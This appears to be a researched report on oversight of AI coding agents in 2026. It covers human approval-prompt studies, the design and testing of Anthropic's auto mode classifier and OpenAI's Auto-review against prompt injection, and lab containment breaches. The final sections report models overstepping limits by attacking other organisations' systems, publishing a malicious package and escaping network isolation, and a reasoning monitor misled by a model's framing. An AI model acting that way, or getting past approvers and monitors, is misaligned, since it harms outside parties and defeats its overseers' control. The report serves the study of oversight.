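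Anthropic sells the checker that won the comparison, and published the result to justify making it the default. It also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. The 89% figure may overstate the checker's performance if those commands resemble the ones Anthropic had in mind when it built the system. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of the checker. It used tasks in which the user's authorisation was deliberately ambiguous, which are probably much harder to judge than a blatantly destructive command.

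The figure for people has different weaknesses. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a reasonable person might approve a destructive command in a disposable environment. Their expertise is also uncertain, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison describes.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, we also can't tell whether a seventh of them were careful people who would have refused nearly every dangerous command, or whether all of them were attentive about a seventh of the time. The difference matters to an employer choosing reviewers, because looking for careful people would help only in the first case.

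None of this comes close to explaining a gap between 13.6% and 89%. The design also has an advantage over the independent experiments because the dangerous command was rare and unexpected, as it would be at work. Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. His doubts were about Anthropic's separate claims on prompt injection, and he wanted more independent confirmation of those.

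In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that switching to the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. The experiment measured average testers, so it provides little evidence about how the checker compares with a careful specialist.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

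This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged those 63 and 937 harmless sessions under manual approval, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged the 63 and 2,562 harmless sessions in auto mode, the share would be 2.4%, even though the rate of serious harm was the same in both modes.

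People also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more work in which a mistake does serious harm. The result is at least consistent with the experiment, since the prompts failed to prevent the harm in each of those manual sessions.

### Experiments in which people were more careful

In independent experiments, people have refused a much larger share of harmful requests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of commands that overstepped the task, such as reading a file of stored passwords.

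Players did worst on "npm run analyze", which, like "npm test", runs a script stored in the project. They approved it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed a script that would send data to an outside website. They also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of routine requests to delete old build files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

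In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to answer a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

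The 59.6% figure may understate how careful participants were. Yan counted an action as overreach if the original request didn't cover it, even when the user might have welcomed it. Participants seem to have used judgement rather than approving by reflex, since they approved 88% of the agent's offers to call the airport and confirm the flight but only 21% of its attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

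*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the danger often lay in steps before the request. In one example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to email it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only the email gives the user no reason to refuse. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

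| Experiment | People answering | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About two thirds |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause, but the rarity of harmful requests is a likely one. Someone who meets a threat in every second or third prompt has more reason to keep reading than someone who has approved 60 harmless commands in a row. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of familiar actions, had only 18 decisions to make and finished in about eleven minutes. People can evidently review requests with some care, but showing them a long stream of shell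 commands, nearly all harmless, is one of the worst ways to get them to do it.

### What developers say about their own habits

Survey results are similar, though people may overstate how careful they are. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

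Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is sensible, and it may well work for a command that plainly deletes something. But it depends on people noticing that a request is risky, and most of the players who approved "npm run analyze" didn't notice the risk.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't reliably review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after controlling for how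 often and how long people had used agents.

Approving a request without reviewing it closely is often reasonable, and Wu and colleagues do not treat it as a mistake. A developer who has watched an agent run the same test command 200 times gains little from studying it again. Developers can also inspect code after the agent writes it and catch errors then. But inspecting the code may not reveal that the agent ran a command that sent a password to a stranger.

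Some people turn permission prompts off and lose the protection they offer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents damaging files and identified user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (some reports involved both). People choose which accidents to publicise, so these proportions may not hold generally, but automatic approval is a large part of the problem.

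### Two factors that multiply

For any set of harmful actions, the protection that an approval step gives is the product of two shares:

share stopped = share that prompts a question × share of those refused

Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If its users had refused harmful actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, confirmation would have stopped about 12.5% of the harmful actions (0.92 × 0.136). This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different products and different kinds of request.

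The multiplication does show that getting users to refuse more harmful actions would help more than getting Operator to ask more often. If Operator had asked every time, the product would rise only to 13.6%. If it still asked 92% of the time but users refused 59.6% of harmful actions, as Yan's participants did, the product would be about 55%. OpenAI has published how often successive models ask, but how often users refuse harmful actions has received far less attention.

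In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before nearly every command, but users turn prompts off at the start of a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are as common in those sessions as in the rest, at most 75% of them can lead to a prompt. If users refused at the same rate as the testers, they would stop about 10% of all harmful actions. Broad allow-rules would reduce this share further.

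### Fewer prompts, and better ones

The most common proposal is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred, and argues that the second will approve a malicious request buried among routine ones. The argument is based on modelling rather than tests on people, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports it.

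The same experiment suggests this would achieve little alone, because the testers' best performance was only 17%. Yan's study suggests the same. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the participant to decide the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in longer sessions.

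Letting users set rules in advance worked worse. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% overall. For access to private information, "never" would have stopped every unwanted action without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The participants couldn't have known how well "never" would work when they set the rules, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

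People seem willing to read plans, judging by the 39% rejection rate, but plan review can't catch a dangerous command that the agent generates an hour later. The agent therefore has to ask some questions during the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirmations at intermediate steps reduced task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. An early correction can keep the agent from building on a mistake, so a well-timed question may save more time than it takes.

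Better explanations have the strongest experimental support. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which is about the least informative option. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people progressively more help with the same decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
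|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Its exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version shows the user that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The statement comes from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's account, so a misled agent can't reword it. This works only because software can track where a file's contents came from.

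Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Going from a log to a stated consequence improved results by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30. A confident but wrong statement might also mislead people more than no statement would, but Hossain and colleagues did not test this.

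The fuller prompts also take twice as long to answer. At the median times, 100 short prompts would take a user about 27 minutes and 100 full explanations about 55, and few people would put up with that. Fuller explanations are therefore practical only if users get fewer prompts. A sandbox or a checker could handle the routine commands, leaving perhaps five requests a day that are worth half a minute each. Salerno and colleagues suggest that those prompts should also include whether the action can be undone and how.

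Employers could also look for fatigue directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether a person disagrees with the agent less often over time, and rotating reviewers between tasks. Disagreement might also fall only because the agent has improved. To find out, a company could use Anthropic's method of occasionally showing staff a dangerous command that will never run and counting how many refuse it.

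## AI models as approvers, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a feature that uses a second AI model to answer permission requests in the user's place. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex about a month later. Anthropic's model reviews most commands before the agent runs them, while OpenAI's reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

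### How an action passes through auto mode

Suppose again that a programmer asks the agent to tidy up a project. The agent wants to read a settings file, edit a source file, install a package and delete an old branch from the shared server. Anthropic designed auto mode to settle the easy cases without a model:

1. The software compares the action with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, and with the user's own rules. The agent can read the settings file at once.
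2. The software allows edits inside the project, so the agent can edit the source file.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. Both the installation and the deletion get this far.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

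The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, however the agent has worded it. The March version had more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending private data outside, weakening security and skipping a review. It also had a few exceptions, including one that let the agent install packages the project already listed, but the agent still couldn't delete the remote branch.

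The programmer can lift many of these blocks by explicitly asking for the action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules apply whatever the user says. The one built-in rule of this kind blocks sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

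The classifier's test is stricter than Christiano's predicted approval, because the user must already have authorised the action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

The user can also set limits in conversation, for example by typing "don't push until I review". Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was such an instruction. It failed because nothing besides the agent enforced it. In auto mode, a separate model also reads the instruction and blocks actions that break it. But Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a written denial rule for any limit that must hold.

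When one agent delegates part of a job to a second, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so whatever the second agent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, checks each action it takes, and reviews the whole record at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the software still delivers the results but attaches a warning.

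### After a refusal

The agent originally received the classifier's reason for each refusal, but newer versions usually send only a fixed notice that the classifier blocked the action. The fixed notice gives the agent less help in finding an alternative, but also in rewording the same command to get past the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the user sees a notification and can retry the action with manual approval. If a session reaches its limit on either consecutive or total blocked actions, auto mode pauses until the user approves a prompted action. Any action the classifier allows resets the consecutive count but not the total.

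Anthropic called these limits a backstop. Originally, if a run reached one with no user at the screen, the program shut down. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the program now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The limits therefore no longer end unattended runs, where a backstop matters most, though the classifier still judges each further attempt.

### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

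Before the classifier reads the session record, the software removes the agent's messages to the user, the agent's descriptions of its commands, and the results of those commands. This leaves mainly the user's messages and the commands themselves. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they cannot influence the classifier, and the results because they can include text from files and web pages, which is where prompt injections come from.

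Yudkowsky's gatekeeper had to listen to the AI, because the conversation was how they would learn whether it was safe to release. The classifier only has to decide whether the user authorised a particular command, and it can usually do that without the agent's account. Anthropic could therefore withhold that account from the classifier, though the agent can still influence the decision because it writes the commands that the classifier reads.

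In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the results. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record helps because it is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. The tests can't separate these two explanations, so they are only weak evidence that agents' accounts had been persuading the classifier.

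Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts without relying on the agent for them. When a command could discard unsaved work, the Claude Code software first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives the project's standing instructions, and the software can also indicate whether a code upload's destination is public or private.

### What Anthropic measured

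Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The counts in brackets follow from its percentages.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (9) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

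The second stage removes about 810 false alarms but lets through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions. To see why Anthropic accepted this, suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are overeager. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions, so roughly one refusal in 90 would be justified. With both stages, the classifier would stop about eight and block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly one in six would be justified. An agent that had to work around 850 needless refusals would get much less done.

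The 17% figure is very uncertain, because nine misses out of 52 are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The set is small because Anthropic needed cases where an agent had really attempted something harmful and someone had recorded it. Employees had refused each action at the time or someone had flagged it later, so the set contains no overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which probably makes the 6.6% figure somewhat too favorable.

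In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), the classifier treated the request as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

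Asking the user would resolve many of these cases. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it reduces both the questions the agent chooses to ask and the approvals it is required to get. This suits someone who wants to leave a job running overnight, but it gives the classifier fewer clear statements of consent to work from.

Anthropic later reported that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, and took this as evidence that the classifier was effective. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

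### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review keeps Codex's sandbox in place and changes only who answers the agent's requests to go beyond it. A separate Codex agent reviews requests that would otherwise wait for the user, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted folders. It does not review commands that can run inside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 actions through the system in an example based on OpenAI's internal use:

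- 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox without review.
- The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue.
- After the remaining three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Cutting that to three is a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's statement that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often. The sandbox still handles 93% of the actions before any model has to judge them.

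| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions judged | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden | Shown |
| Results of earlier commands | Mostly hidden | Shown where relevant |
| Agent's private reasoning | Hidden | Hidden |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

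OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check things that Anthropic's classifier can't, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. It can also inspect files itself, though it rarely does. But the agent's account of events and any hostile text in the results can mislead it.

Claude Code and Codex also differ in how far a user can override a refusal. In Claude Code, a user can retry a blocked action and approve it, and that approval is final. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the request goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if OpenAI's policy or the employer's doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

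Trębacz and colleagues report these detection rates:

| Cases that the reviewer should refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, in three categories of attack | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, in all categories | 90.2% |
| Whole sessions from the hard part of MonitoringBench, a test of monitoring systems | 96.1% |

In the last row, a session counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse at least one action in it. The difference between the two prompt-injection figures comes from attacks that delete or alter data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that the researchers often agreed.

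OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. This measures agreement with users, who may have been clicking without reading, so the reviewer may have been right not to approve some of the other 0.9%. The 90.3% recall on overeager actions looks better than Anthropic's 83%, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so readers can't calculate how uncertain its rates are.

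### Tests by outsiders

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier missed, then retested the classifier after Anthropic made changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo withheld a second set of attacks from Anthropic to test whether the improvement extended beyond the cases Anthropic had seen. On that set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original miss rate on that set was also 12%, misses would have fallen from 120 to about 78 per 1,000 attacks. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

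Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, making 720 attempts per model and setting.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Each of three Claude models, auto mode | 0% (0 of 720) |
| The same company's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
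| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

Anthropic's models resisted almost all of these attacks without any approver. Their 0.09% attack success rate means fewer than one success in 720 attacks on average, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. The test therefore provides good evidence about the models but very little about auto mode. Auto-review had much more to catch, and attacks succeeded 69% less often with it than with full access, though the sandbox may account for part of that.

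Other features of the test limit the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs built its own connection to the browser and left out the protections in the companies' browser products. The software versions dated from mid-July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Ten attempts at the same scenario aren't ten independent tests, so even no successes in 72 scenarios would be consistent with successes in a few per cent of similar scenarios.

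The design was otherwise unfavourable to Anthropic, because Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. Still, Anthropic chose the evaluator and published the result in an announcement of its own product. Anthropic also disclosed the Apollo pilot in that announcement, without saying whether it had paid for the pilot.

Academic tests without Anthropic's involvement have been less favourable. Ji and colleagues gave the agent 128 tasks with a deliberately unclear target or scope, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. The classifier itself judged 160 of the actions, missing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

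Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks, and see no contradiction between the two. Their result fits Anthropic's own finding that most of the classifier's errors involve consent, since these tasks made consent as hard to judge as possible. The result dates from April, before Anthropic added dozens of rules and gave the classifier more information about the project, so the current error rate may be lower.

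### Judging what a command does

The most basic objection to both products is that a model, like a person, can learn little from a command such as "npm test". In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a stricter approver would not solve this, because it would also block the command in projects where it is harmless.

They built an alternative called Caper, which tries the command out first:

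1. The software saves a copy of the agent's whole working environment, with the network switched off.
2. It runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It prepares a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords.
4. A model compares these effects with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, the software restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

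Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same agent and approver model. Of 682 tasks that could cause harm, 14.8% had a harmful outcome with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. Of 102 tasks in which the command's wording didn't reveal the harm, 62.7% had a harmful outcome with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Caper also blocked fewer harmless commands (2.0% compared with 3.9%).

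The approver in both cases was an OpenAI model, so these rates don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The second set of tasks also suits Caper unusually well, because Wu and colleagues designed it around the weakness that Caper addresses. But the harmless commands had the same wording as the harmful ones, and an approver that is given only the wording can't tell them apart.

Asking a model to predict the effects was not an adequate substitute for observing them. In a version of the test outside Claude Code, an approver given predicted effects left 3.9% of tasks harmed, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. Given observed effects, it left 7.8% of tasks harmed and blocked 1.0% of the harmless commands.

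A trial run can't show everything a command would do. Deleting a branch on a shared server changes another computer, so restoring a local copy doesn't undo it. If the trial ran with the network off, the report would show only that the command had tried to connect. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. Wu and colleagues did not test Auto-review, because it judges only requests to leave the sandbox and most of the harms in their tasks would never have reached it.

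### What the designers don't claim

Both companies say that their approver can fail and are fairly specific about which risks it addresses. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has misled it through prompt injection, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for the first two because it had examples of them. It wrote in March that it was not seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice, though it tests every model for this.

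A block works the same way whatever the agent's motive, so the classifier may also stop a model with bad intentions if its action breaks a rule. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement, since it might reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI are blunter, writing that nobody should treat Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. The reviewer checks individual requests at the sandbox boundary, not what happens inside the sandbox. A scheming model might make requests that look harmless, so they recommend other kinds of monitoring as well. In testing, they also found that the reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving a command, and they don't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees.

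These disclaimers exclude the kind of AI that the early forum writers worried about most, one that wants to escape. Hiding the agent's arguments would make as much sense with such an AI as with an overeager assistant, but Anthropic's tests cover only the overeager assistant, which is the easier case.

OpenAI also regards Auto-review as an interim arrangement. Trębacz and colleagues hope that people can eventually trust agents with the same permissions employees have. They place this in "the far future", which might mean late 2026, according to a footnote.

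### Objections and replies

On the day auto mode launched, Willison wrote that he still wanted a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules, and that he trusted this far more than protection that relies on a model. He also noted that the default rules allow the agent to install packages a project lists, so they would not protect against a listed package that someone had tampered with. When Anthropic published its comparison with human testers in August, Willison pointed out that the classifier had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

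In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended auto mode by comparing it with what people actually did. He thought it was not entirely safe but much safer than switching off all checks, and he noted that many people had been clicking "yes" mostly without thinking. The argument is strong for those users, and the experiment with 1,053 testers supports it, but it is weaker for someone who was already using a sandbox.

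Willison and Anthropic disagree less than this suggests. In its account of how it contains its products, Anthropic writes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail, and that it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach. When it launched auto mode, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

The remaining disagreement is about what ordinary users should get by default. Auto-review works only with Codex's sandbox in place. Anthropic's documentation, by contrast, does not list isolation as a requirement for auto mode and describes a sandbox as an additional defence. An auto mode user who accepts the defaults may therefore have nothing to limit the damage when the classifier misses a harmful action.

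Willison's doubts have held up best on prompt injection. He reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu said in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". After an outside researcher got past auto mode in August, Willison (2026) agreed with the researcher that anyone whose agent might attract an attack should run it in a sandbox.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode launched in March as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan, who had to switch it on. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July and announced on 7 August that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users on those plans also stopped paying for the computing the classifier needs. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though the software might show them a one-time prompt to change.

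Anthropic had several reasons to move quickly. In its tests, the classifier did better than typical users, and long jobs are more practical when nobody has to sit and approve them. It also reported that business users of auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. These users had chosen the mode, so they may already have been more productive or had more suitable work.

Business customers initially had to opt in, so that their administrators had time to review the change. By 28 September, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described a version with auto mode as the general default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps for individual and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

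The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's documentation gave the same default for the terminal and the VS Code editor in early December. Sessions start in manual mode when a script runs Claude Code without a user present, when developers build on it with Anthropic's toolkit, and when it is configured for American health-privacy law. Users and administrators can also choose manual mode, or keep auto mode and add rules that require a prompt for particular actions.

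## Containment and halt procedures inside laboratories, 2026

Auto mode and Auto-review supervise commercially released models. Before release, a laboratory may run a model whose safety training is incomplete, or switch off a model's safeguards to test what it can do. During 2026, several models run this way reached real computer systems that their developers had meant to keep them away from. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a capable system that they did not fully trust and had to decide what it could reach, a position close to the one that subscribers to the Extropians and SL4 lists had imagined in 2002.

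### Anthropic's four incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises, obtained from an outside company called Irregular, in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

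The isolation therefore existed only in the instructions. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Anthropic was also slow to find out. It searched about 141,000 records of test runs, identified three incidents, and reported them on 30 July. The search missed some relevant records, and a fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

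In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. To test the models' reasoning, researchers restarted them partway through the recorded runs, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most, had published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems had installed it. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the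 model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight, so these were not the escapes that the early forum writers feared. They were more like the deletion of Replit's database, although the Claude models kept going for many hours and attacked strangers.

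Anthropic ran several monitoring systems on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had apparently concluded that its surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. This result recalls the gatekeeper debate because it shows that a model can lead an approver into a mistake even without trying to, which is a further reason to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

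Better isolation would not prevent every such incident, because some tests need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### OpenAI's two pauses

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

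OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended the monitoring. It also adopted a rule that gives staff 30 minutes to prove an alarm false when the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

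On 20 September, a research model in training reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot while working on a research question. It was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

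The first assumption was wrong because the network restrictions had a gap, but the second held up fairly well. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That is five times as long as the August rule allowed for the most serious alerts. A safety case that covers detection also needs to show that the run will stop once a problem is detected.

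OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The model involved did not return to training, and OpenAI planned a new run with changes to its alignment training. Asking a chatbot for help is minor compared with breaking into another company, so the pause makes more sense as a response to the failure of two safeguards on the same day.

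### From research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the resulting procedures for three stages: research, use by OpenAI staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

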